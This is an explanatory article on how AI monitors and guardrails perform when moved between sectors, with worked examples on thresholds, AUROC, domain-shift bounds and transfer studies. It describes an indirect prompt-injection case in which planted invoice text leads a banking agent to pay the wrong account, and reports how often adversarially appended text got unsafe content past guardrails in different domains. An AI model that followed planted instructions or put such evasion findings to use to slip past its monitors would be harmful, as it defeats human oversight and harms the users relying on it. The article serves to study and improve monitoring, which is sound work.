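# How well AI monitors work when they are moved from one sector to another

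## What a monitor is and how its performance is scored

A monitor is a detector that runs alongside an AI system. It scores the system's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions, and raises an alert when the score reaches a chosen level. Firms use monitors to catch misuse by customers, attacks by outsiders and malfunctions. Developers build most monitors from examples, which often come from a single sector. When a monitor is moved to another sector, whoever installs it has to decide how far its test results from the first sector apply there.

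The word "monitoring" is also used much more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to any measurement of an AI system in operation, from server performance to legal compliance. The report describes the field's common terminology as nascent and lists monitoring's heavy dependence on the use case among the barriers to doing it well. One participant in the workshops behind the report remarked that finance has refined threat models for finding indicators of harm, while other sectors are still working towards them. If that is right, it is easy to see why another sector would want to borrow a monitor from finance. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use the word in a narrower sense, closer to the one needed here. In *Building Production-Ready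 Probes For Gemini*, "monitoring" refers to extra systems that run at deployment time and try to detect harmful requests.

### A bank's monitor in a hospital

Suppose a bank has an AI agent that handles customers' requests by calling tools that look up balances, prepare payments and send e-mail. A session is the record of one request, from the customer's message through every tool call to the final reply. Now and then, the agent opens an invoice containing planted instructions to pay a different account, and it makes the payment. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection and describe the session as hijacked. The bank collects past sessions, labels the hijacked ones and builds a monitor from the labelled collection. Later, a hospital installs the same monitor, unchanged, on an assistant that searches patient records and sends messages to staff.

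*AgentDrift* (2026) is a public collection of synthetic agent sessions, some of them hijacked, in five areas: e-mail, banking, web, coding and medical work. It contains 103 tools, and no two areas share a tool (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*). A monitor that learned which banking tools tend to appear in hijacked sessions would therefore find none of those tools in the medical sessions.

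The bank's monitor is an anomaly detector that judges one session at a time. A survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), describes anomaly detection as finding departures from normal or expected behaviour, and treats locating or explaining a failure as a separate task. An alert marks a session as suspect but may leave someone else to find the reason. Unusual behaviour is also not necessarily bad. A monitor whose baseline comes only from the bank may rate an ordinary hospital session as very unusual.

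A drift detector, by contrast, checks whether a whole batch or stream of cases has changed from a reference period. Suppose the bank stores the length of every session for one month and then compares each new week with that month. One standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, plots a curve for each period showing the share of sessions that lasted less than any given time, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 70% of sessions in the reference month ended within a minute and only 50% do this week, the gap at one minute is 0.20. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed, and the detector raises an alert when the p-value falls below a limit such as 0.05. With that limit, about one unchanged week in twenty will set off an alert by chance.

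Neither detector can replace the other. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit that checks machine-learning data, points out that a batch can pass a drift test while containing a handful of real anomalies, too few to move the overall distribution. Three hijacked sessions among a week's thousands, for example, would not move it. A batch can also fail the test when nothing in it is wrong. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of a shop whose young customers suddenly visit fewer pages. The cause could be a harmless marketing campaign aimed at older people, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data pipeline, and the drift alert alone cannot show which.

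Product names are not a reliable guide to what a product does. *AgentDrift* supplies data for judging single sessions, and *DriftNet* (2026), a classifier trained on that data, is an anomaly detector despite its name.

### From score to threshold to alert

Most anomaly detectors give each case a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alert, and it is normally chosen using data from the place where the monitor was developed. Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacked sessions in its training data, then kept it fixed. On new sessions from the same collection, one of their detectors, a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, caught 68% of the attacks. So a threshold can miss its target even without a change of sector. Using the same threshold in a new sector also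 assumes that scores mean the same thing there. If every hospital session scores somewhat higher than a comparable bank session, perhaps because its tools are unfamiliar, a threshold chosen for the bank will flag more innocent sessions for the hospital's staff to review, even if the monitor still scores hijacked sessions above normal ones.

Monitors differ in what happens after an alert. In the setting that Abbasi and colleagues studied, the monitor scores a session after it has ended, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. The analyst therefore learns of an attack only afterwards, when the money may be gone. Other monitors score each step while the agent is still working. For these, *AgentDrift* labels the earliest point at which an alarm would have been justified. Kramár and colleagues score the user's request, so an alert can trigger a protective measure before the system continues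 with its reply.

Four kinds of monitor recur in the research:

- A trained classifier of text or action logs learns from labelled examples to separate good cases from bad ones, as *DriftNet* does with tool-call sessions.
- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text.
- A prompted monitor is a language model that receives a description in words of what to look for, without training on examples of the task.
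- A statistical drift test compares a batch of cases with a reference batch, as in the bank's weekly comparison.

AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues included in their tests, is an example of a prompted monitor. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. If the answer is yes at any step, the monitor flags the session. Such a monitor may return only a yes or a no. To get a graded score from one of the two models they used, the researchers took the probability it assigned to the answer "true".

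The choice between kinds of monitor often depends on how much computation they need. A probe needs little because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed, whereas a prompted monitor needs a second language model to read everything. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by using the probe's result when its score was very low or very high and sending the cases in between to the language model. Their combination used the language model for less than a tenth of requests and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

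The kinds of monitor also differ in what they keep from the bank. A trained classifier or a probe has weights fitted to the bank's examples. A prompted monitor keeps only its instructions, though these can also be specific to banking ("flag any transfer to an unknown account"). A drift test keeps the bank's reference period, which a hospital would presumably have to replace.

### Scoring a monitor on four counts

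Suppose the bank tests its monitor on 1,000 sessions that it has labelled by hand, 100 of them hijacked. The counts are invented.

| | Hijacked | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Researchers also call it recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good cases that the monitor flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Each rate uses only one column of the table.

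The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on the base rate because it is calculated along a row, which combines cases from both columns. If the base rate were 1% and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alert in seven would be correct.

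All of these figures except the base rate also depend on the threshold. If the bank lowered it, the monitor might catch 90 of the hijacked sessions and flag 135 of the normal ones. The detection rate would rise to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 15%, while precision would fall to 40%, even though the monitor's ability to tell the two groups apart had not changed.

To measure that ability without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The bank's test contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one hijacked and one normal session. If the hijacked session scores higher in 83,700 of them,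 the AUROC is 0.93. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every bad case above every good one scores 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing monitors across data sets, but it doesn't show how many alerts will be false.

All of these numbers depend on how someone decided to classify each session as good or bad. The sessions used in *DriftNet* include failed attacks, in which the agent met the planted text and resisted it, and "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble an attack, such as one where the agent handles a genuine security warning. Abbasi and colleagues counted failed attacks as good cases in training and scored them separately in testing. A bank that wanted to hear about every attempt would count failed attacks as bad cases and get different rates from the same monitor.

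The hospital has a harder time filling in the table. It can count its alerts on the first day and calculate precision once staff have reviewed them. But it can't estimate the detection rate unless someone also checks a sample of the sessions that raised no alert, since some of those may have been hijacked. Leest and colleagues note that many systems in operation get their correct labels late or only in part. The problem is worse for a drift detector, because each of its cases is a whole batch. A bank that tests weekly has 52 cases a year, and perhaps two or three in which something really changed.

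### A change of sector, of time or of model

A sector here means a field of activity with its own tasks, vocabulary, records and rules, such as finance, healthcare, law or defence. A monitor is built with data from the source sector and then moved to the target sector. Researchers more often write about "domains", which do not always match sectors. Banking and medical work in *AgentDrift* are close to sectors, but e-mail and coding occur in every sector. Evidence about domains therefore applies to sectors only to the extent that the domains differ in the ways sectors do.

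Two other changes can make a monitor less effective even when it stays in its sector. One is the passage of time. *DriftGuard* (2026) follows a moderation system for toxic online comments over time, keeping the type of material the same. A drift test on the comments as a whole raised no alert, but a narrower test for identity-related harm did. The bank will face the same problem as its customers and their attackers change their habits.

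The other is an update of the monitored model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained activation probes on two language models, froze the probes, updated the models and scored the probes again on the same test examples. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save money, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new material, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Because the test examples stayed the same, the whole loss came from the change to the model. Duan observes that monitors that read only text are easier to move between models because they do not depend on a particular model's internals.

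In practice, the model and the sector change together. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) measured the effects of changing the model and the data, separately and together, using probes designed to work on more than one model. The probes predicted whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. Their average AUROC was 0.82 with the same model and the same collection of problems, 0.78 with another model, 0.75 with another collection, and 0.71 when both changed. Two collections of mathematics problems are far more alike than a bank and a hospital, so these losses are a poor guide to the losses between sectors, but the design is the right one to copy. If the hospital's assistant runs on a different model from the bank's agent, and the monitor does worse there, the hospital cannot attribute the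 loss to healthcare until someone has tested the monitor on bank sessions with the hospital's model.

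## What can differ between two sectors

If the hospital's assistant runs on the same model as the bank's agent, any loss of performance must come from the change of sector. The hospital then wants to know whether an alert deserves as much trust there as it did at the bank. An argument that it does needs four premises:

1. What counts as bad is the same in both sectors.
2. The score responds to the bad behaviour, and not to something that merely accompanied it at the bank.
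3. The threshold gives the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate.
4. Bad cases are about as common.

Therefore the hospital can trust the monitor's alerts as much as the bank did.

If trust means precision, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. With b for the base rate, r for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Any sector with the same three numbers as the bank gets the same precision, 64%, provided that "bad" means the same thing in both. The formula doesn't include what the monitor's score responds to. This still matters because, until the hospital has its own labelled sessions, its only reason to expect the bank's rates is a belief about why the monitor worked at the bank.

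### What breaks the argument

Sectors have different rules, so what counts as harmful can differ between them even when they use the same term. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a privacy violation, which is defined differently on social media than in a personnel department. Some risks are also confined almost entirely to one sector, as the sharing of intimate images without consent is to social media.

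A monitor can also rely on a cue that accompanies hijacking in only one of the sectors. If most of the bank's hijacked sessions include a payment to a new account, a classifier could score well by looking for new payees, without learning anything about planted instructions. The bank's own test wouldn't reveal this, because new payees accompany hijacking in the test sessions too. The hospital's assistant makes no payments, so its hijacked sessions would look ordinary to the classifier.

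A monitor's error rates can change even if it has learned the right thing, for instance because all its scores are higher in the new sector. Attacks may also be rarer there, for example because a hospital's assistant is less profitable to attack than a bank's, and then a larger share of the alerts will be false.

### Four kinds of shift

Statisticians describe differences between sectors using X, what the monitor reads about a case, and Y, whether the case is bad. P(Y | X) is the probability that a case is bad given what the monitor reads.

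| Shift | What changes between source and target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) changes; P(Y \| X) stays the same | The hospital has longer sessions, but any given session deserves the same label in both places |
| Label shift | P(Y) changes; P(X \| Y) stays the same | Hijacking is rarer at the hospital but looks the same when it happens |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) changes | The same session is bad at the bank and acceptable at the hospital |
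| Unseen inputs | Some X occur in the target but have probability zero in the source | The hospital's assistant calls tools that the bank does not have |

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) uses the term "overlap" for the condition that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Leest and colleagues call a change over time in P(X) "feature drift" and one in P(Y | X) "concept drift".

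Label shift does the least damage. If bad cases and good cases each look as they did before, the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same and only precision changes. Covariate shift can change the rates even though no case changes its label. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attacks hidden in e-mails and 40% of those hidden in PDF files. If 80% of the bank's attacks come by e-mail and the rest in PDF files, the detection rate is 80%. If the proportions are reversed at the hospital, it is 50%. For unseen inputs, the bank's test gives no evidence about either rate, so researchers have to measure them by running experiments on unfamiliar tools.

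Concept shift is any change in P(Y | X), so it can occur even when two sectors agree on what is bad. For example, if the base rate of hijacking falls from 10% to 1% and nothing else changes, a session that had a 50% chance of being hijacked now has a chance of about 8%.

### Access to records at night

An employee who opens a customer's record at three in the morning looks suspicious at a bank, but hospital nurses open patient records at that hour every night. This difference can exist even if both employers define improper access in the same way, as opening a record without a work-related reason.

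| | Bank, day | Bank, night | Hospital, day | Hospital, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accesses | 9,800 | 200 | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Improper accesses | 40 | 60 | 65 | 35 |

A monitor that flags every night access catches 60% of improper accesses at the bank, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a precision of 30%. At the hospital it catches 35%, with a false-alarm rate of 35% and a precision of 1%, which is no better than flagging accesses at random. Both places have the same definition of "bad" and the same base rate. The monitor fails at the hospital because night access is linked to improper access only at the bank.

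The same difference between two sectors can be concept shift, covariate shift or an unseen input, depending on what the monitor reads. If a monitor moved from the bank to the hospital reads only the time of each access, the difference is concept shift, because the probability that a night access is improper falls from 30% to 1%. Suppose the monitor also reads the duty roster and the list of people assigned to each case. The two employers might then agree that access by someone on duty and assigned to the case is proper at any hour. The difference would become covariate shift, because the hospital would differ only in having many more such accesses at night. But if the bank has no night staff, its logs contain no examples of an assigned employee on duty at three in the morning, so the hospital's most ordinary night access is an unseen input.

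The case becomes harder if the bank forbids all access at night, whatever the reason. A clerk who opened a record at night for a good reason would then break the bank's rules, while a nurse with an equally good reason would break none of the hospital's, so no further detail about the employee would let one rule fit both cases. A developer could add the sector to the inputs, but a monitor built only on bank data would never have seen a hospital case. Someone would still have to supply hospital examples or tell the monitor the hospital's rule.

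### A limit on the error in the new sector

Learning theory has a result that puts several of these differences into one inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h chosen from some class of possible rules, such as all linear classifiers. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a function that labels them, and they measure error as the share of cases that h labels wrongly. Leaving aside the uncertainty that comes from finite samples, their bound is

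target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½D + λ

D measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that rules of this class can detect. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree with each other in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

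The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In the hospital, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½D higher in the hospital than at the bank, and at the bank they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h in the hospital is therefore at most its error at the bank plus ½D plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the two places.

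In the first version of the night example, suppose the class contains four rules: flag night accesses, flag day accesses, flag everything and flag nothing. The night rule mislabels 1.8% of the bank's accesses. Night accesses make up 2% of the total at the bank and 35% at the hospital, so ½D is 33%. The best joint rule is to flag nothing, which is wrong 1% of the time in each place, so λ is 2%. The bound on the night rule's error at the hospital is therefore 1.8% + 33% + 2% = 36.8%, and its actual error there is 35.3%.

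Now suppose the bank forbids all night access, the hospital allows access at any hour, and 20% of accesses in each place happen at night. The inputs are identical, so D is zero. But any rule based only on the time must mislabel the night accesses in one of the two places, so λ is 20%. The night rule makes no mistakes at the bank but has a 20% error rate at the hospital. A drift detector comparing the two sets of inputs would find no difference, which fits Leest and colleagues' warning that some failures never appear as a detectable shift.

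λ also limits how low the target error can be. It is the smallest total error that any rule in the class can achieve across the two domains, so the target error of h is at least λ minus its source error. If the correct answers differ between the bank and the hospital in many cases, a monitor that fits the bank closely will make many errors at the hospital, and more bank data can't help.

A small λ does not guarantee a useful monitor. A monitor that never raised an alert gave a λ of only 2%, because improper access is rare, yet such a monitor is useless. The theory's error measure weights all mistakes equally, but someone choosing a monitor needs to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

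### Why the bound rarely gives a usable number

Estimating λ requires labelled cases from the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled cases to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. D needs no labels, but computing it exactly is impractical even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. This method underestimates D, but the bound requires an overestimate.

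Then there is the allowance for finite samples. The full theorem adds

4 × √((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where v measures the flexibility of the class of rules, m is the number of unlabelled cases from each domain, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. In their experiments on product reviews, v was 1,601 and each domain had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 5,000 and δ = 5%, this term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take some 420 million unlabelled cases from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues say themselves that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers.

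Their experiments support a more modest use of the theory. The easier it was to tell two kinds of review apart, such as books and clothing, the more accuracy a sentiment classifier tended to lose when trained on one and tested on the other. A hospital could make the same comparison before installing a monitor, using unlabelled sessions from both sectors. If the two sectors share no tools, though, a classifier can separate them perfectly by tool names. That makes ½D equal to 1, so the bound allows any error rate, even for a monitor that ignores tool names.

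Most later bounds have the same problems. Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 of them and found that 22 contained a term that can't be estimated without target labels or further assumptions. None of the original papers included a calculation of the whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then tested four bounds on images of digits and on X-rays, in conditions chosen to be favourable, with covariate shift and full overlap. All four came out above 1 until the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation, which made some of them tight. They also point out that no statistical test can verify the assumption of covariate shift without target labels, which are not available in this setting.

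Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, offer the best evidence that it is possible to calculate a usable bound on a classifier's target error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and to disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target data. If the two still disagree little on the target data, the first classifier's error there is probably low. On a wide range of image benchmarks, the bound held almost every time and remained informative for accuracy drops as large as 70%. It assumes that the first classifier's answers differ from the true labels no more than they differ from the critic's answers. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound's accuracy depends critically on how well one estimates the disagreement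 between the two classifiers.

The method doesn't work when two sectors label the same inputs differently. In the example of the bank that forbids night access and the hospital that allows it, the two sets of accesses look the same, so a critic that agrees with the monitor on the bank's accesses must also agree with it on the hospital's. The bound would then put the hospital error near zero when it is 20%. Rosenfeld and Garg accept that no one can bound the error after a shift without making assumptions.

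### Guardrails tested against sector rules

Researchers can't calculate from theory how well a monitor will work in a new sector, so they have to test it under that sector's own rules. Kang and colleagues did this with Poly-Guard for guardrails, which are monitors that screen what people send to a language model and what it replies. Poly-Guard covers eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. It has no healthcare or defence domain.

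The researchers used a software agent to collect more than 150 policy documents, including guidance from US financial regulators and state bar associations, and GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that each broke a given rule. For each unsafe example, the researchers had a model write a safe one on the same topic, so that a guardrail couldn't classify the examples correctly just by detecting sensitive words. The dataset contains more than 100,000 examples, about half of them unsafe.

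They scored 19 guardrails by F1, which combines precision and the detection rate into one number, 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate). Five of the guardrails illustrate the range, with F1 multiplied by 100:

| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
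| Aegis Defensive | 75.4 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |

A guardrail that flagged everything would score about 67 on such data, but none of the 19 guardrails reached that score in code generation. Nine scored above 50 in finance, and all nine scored lower in law, by 2 to 23 points.

Some of that fall may be because the legal examples are harder. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because the guardrails' ranking also changes. Aegis Defensive beat LlamaGuard 2 by 11 points in finance but trailed it by 10 in law. Kang and colleagues suggest that guardrails do best on the kind of material their developers concentrated on. However, they didn't train any guardrail on a single sector, so these differences don't directly measure how much performance a monitor loses when it moves from finance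 to law.

The scores also can't show which premise failed. Several commercial guardrails return only a verdict, so the tests did not use measures that vary the threshold. A guardrail that misses half the violations in education may be unable to distinguish them from safe content, or its threshold may be too high. Half the test examples are unsafe by design, so precision in these tests is a poor guide to precision where violations are rare.

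Guardrails also resisted attacks better in some domains than in others. The researchers took unsafe examples that five leading guardrails had all caught and appended text designed to mislead the guardrails. The altered examples got past WildGuard 4% of the time in finance and 35% in human resources. They got past LLM Guard, which is built on GPT-4o, 33% of the time in finance and 99% in code generation.

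The version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings, *PolyGuard*, describes the same eight domains and 19 guardrails. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that covers medical rules. It contains 106,009 real cases, gathered by a web-searching agent, under 74 regulations and policies, including the US health-privacy law HIPAA and EU rules on medical devices and money laundering. It too leaves out defence. The test is to classify the conduct in each case as permitted or prohibited, and the score is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers.

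Two guardrails from 2024, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, scored only 38% and 28%, and Llama Guard 3 fell to 19% on HIPAA. Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model, scored 89%. Answering "permitted" every time would earn about 28% on the whole collection. Hu and colleagues blame overly narrow safety training. A more specific explanation, based on the first premise, is that developers trained these guardrails to recognise harmful content, and an account of a clinic that mishandled its records can describe a clear breach of the law without containing any.

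## How the loss from changing sector is measured

To measure the loss, researchers have to train a monitor on labelled cases from one sector, test it on labelled cases from another, and compare the result with a baseline score. There are two sensible baselines, and they can give very different estimates of the loss.

### Three tests of transfer

A transfer matrix is a table of monitors' scores, with a row for each training sector and a column for each test sector. With three sectors, researchers train three monitors and get nine scores. The diagonal contains the home scores, which are each monitor's scores on new cases from its own sector, and the rest are transferred scores. A full matrix requires a lot of labelled data, because every sector needs enough cases for both training and testing.

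A leave-one-domain-out test trains a monitor on all domains but one, tests it on the remaining domain, and repeats this for each domain. The test suits a hospital whose supplier has data from banks, law firms and shops but none from hospitals.

In both tests the domains often come from a single collection, so they can have more in common than real sectors do. For example, one language model generated the sessions in all five areas of *AgentDrift*. Researchers can also test the monitor on a separate dataset that other people built for their own purposes. This is closer to what happens when a hospital installs a bank's monitor, but many things may change at once, and a low score doesn't show which change caused it. When Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors from *AgentDrift* to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real agents, the tools, the attacks, the way of producing sessions and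 the meaning of the labels all changed.

### Source drop and target gap

The source drop is the monitor's home score minus its transferred score, which measures how much worse the monitor does after the move. The target gap measures how much worse the transferred monitor does than the same kind of monitor trained in the target sector. It is the locally trained monitor's home score minus the transferred score.

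Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) define both measures in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, but call the second one the target drop. Their example uses three imaginary domains, A, B and C, in which models trained and tested on the same domain score 90, 80 and 70 respectively.

| Move | Home score in source | Transferred score | Home score in target | Source drop | Target gap |
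|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

A model trained in A loses 15 points when it is moved to either new domain. In C it still beats the model trained there, so that loss only shows that C is a harder domain. A model moved from C to A gains 15 points, so its users would see no problem, but a model trained in A would have scored 5 points more.

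The two measures differ by exactly the difference between the home scores:

source drop = target gap + (source home score − target home score)

Over a complete matrix, the average source drop equals the average target gap, because every domain serves equally often as source and as target. The averages therefore can't show how much the two measures differ for any particular move.

Calderon and colleagues measured both in more than 14,000 moves between domains, using 21 language models and seven tasks. For models trained on the source domain, the difference in home scores explained at least three quarters of the variation in the source drop in five of the seven tasks. Some of that is arithmetic, because the source drop includes this difference. Still, a large source drop often reflects a harder target rather than poor transfer. In every task, the transferred score also tracked the home score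 in the target more closely than the home score in the source. If monitors behave the same way, the bank's test result is a weak guide to how well its monitor will work in a hospital.

A small loss doesn't mean that a monitor is good. One of the seven tasks was to find which features of a product a reviewer praises or criticises. The average F1 of the best of the trained models fell from 74.4 in the domain it was trained on to 47.2 in other domains. GPT-4, which saw only four worked examples in its prompt, fell from 51.0 to 47.9 when the examples came from another domain. GPT-4 lost far less, but its final score was nearly the same.

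A hospital needs the source drop to know whether the bank's published figures still apply. To decide whether to pay staff to label its own sessions, it needs the target gap, which depends on how many sessions they could label. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain within a task the same number of training examples, usually thousands, and a hospital with fifty labelled sessions couldn't expect to build as good a local monitor. It could label thousands and measure the target gap itself, but by then it would have paid for the labels, so it has to estimate the gap from published studies of similar moves.

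### Hallucination detectors in six domains

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) presents a transfer matrix that includes both finance and law. It starts from *H-Neurons* (2025), which reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, are enough to predict whether the model will hallucinate. *H-Neurons* also reported that neurons identified with simple questions still predict hallucinations in specialised domains.

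Vaddi and Vaddi asked five models 1,000 questions from each of six domains and counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match the correct one. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the size of its output weights to estimate how much it contributed to the model's computation. For each domain, they then fitted a classifier to these values, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, so that each monitor uses only a small set of neurons. They tested each model's six monitors in all six domains. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five models.

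| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
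| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The mean is 0.783 in the original sector and 0.563 in other sectors. The difference between the two means ranges from 0.160 to 0.294 across models, so no single model is responsible for the result.

The finance monitor scored 0.811 in finance and 0.595 in law, where a monitor trained on law scored 0.796. The source drop is therefore 0.216 (0.811 − 0.595) and the target gap is 0.201 (0.796 − 0.595). The two figures are close because the monitors scored similarly in their own sectors.

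The two measures give very different results for moves to and from code. The general-knowledge monitor has the largest source drop in the matrix, 0.351, when it moves to code. But even a monitor trained on code scores only 0.585 there, so the target gap is just 0.075. When the code monitor moves to general knowledge, the source drop is only 0.115 because its score on code was already low, but the target gap is 0.391, the largest in the matrix.

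### Counting the loss from chance

Vaddi and Vaddi say that a transferred monitor loses about 28% of its discriminative power, which they calculate by dividing the drop in AUROC (0.220) by the monitor's AUROC in its original sector (0.783). But a monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, not zero, so by the same calculation a monitor reduced to guessing would have lost only 36%.

It makes more sense to count from chance:

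share lost = (home score − transferred score) / (home score − 0.5)

The monitors scored 0.283 above chance in their original sector and 0.063 above chance after a move, so they lost 78% of their margin over chance. The loss is still 72% when code is excluded as both an original and a new sector, so code isn't the reason for it. A monitor moved from finance to law drops from 0.311 above chance to 0.095, a loss of 69%.

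This percentage is less reliable when the home score is near 0.5. The code monitors' home score is only 0.085 above 0.5, so a small error in any of the scores changes the percentage greatly.

Averages can also hide results below chance. The law monitors' mean AUROC on moral questions was 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the five models' separate scores ran from 0.256 to 0.779. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.256 usually gives the correct answer the higher score, when it should do the opposite. Its scores still carry information, but a hospital that didn't know they were reversed would be better off without the monitor.

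### Subject or task format

The main weakness of the study is that the task changes along with the subject:

| Domain | Task | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Trivia questions | Free text |
| Law | Choosing the correct holding of a court case | Five options |
| Finance | Labelling the sentiment of phrases from financial news | Three labels |
| Science | School science questions | Four options |
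| Moral | Judging whether an act is wrong | Two labels |
| Code | Deciding whether code has a security flaw | Two labels |

In the finance task, a model "hallucinates" if it calls a neutral sentence positive. This has little to do with what people usually mean by hallucination in finance, such as an invented revenue figure. The argument for trusting a transferred monitor starts from the premise that "bad" means the same thing in both places. If a bank is mainly concerned about invented figures, that premise is false, however well the monitor transfers.

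The form of the answer could also explain some of the pattern. Law and science transfer to each other better than any other pair, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both require structured reasoning, but they are also the only two multiple-choice tasks. The results below chance could also come from how models choose labels. If most of a model's mistakes in one task come from choosing the same label too often, a monitor can do well there by detecting that label, and it will fail in any task where that label is usually right. Vaddi and Vaddi prefer to explain these results by neurons that play opposite roles in different domains, but their data can't show which explanation is correct.

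There are other reasons not to rely on single cells. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each cell contains only 26 to 264 test answers, so sampling error alone can change its score considerably. A robustness analysis in the same paper also gives different home scores for the same monitors. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scores 0.662 in finance in that analysis, against 0.890 in the matrix. Using the robustness figures for all five models, the mean home score in finance would be 0.737, and the source drop from finance to law would shrink from 0.216 to 0.142. The overall mean would barely change, from 0.783 to 0.793, so the general finding is more secure than the figure for any one pair of sectors.

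Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used nearly the same method but did not vary the task. Their three question sets cover general trivia, biomedicine and questions that people typed into a search engine, and all require short factual answers in free text. They had one model, Gemma 3 4B, answer each question ten times, and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time.

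| Trained on | Trivia | Biomedical | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | **0.811** | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| Biomedical | 0.626 | **0.969** | 0.646 |
| Web questions | 0.684 | 0.809 | **0.702** |

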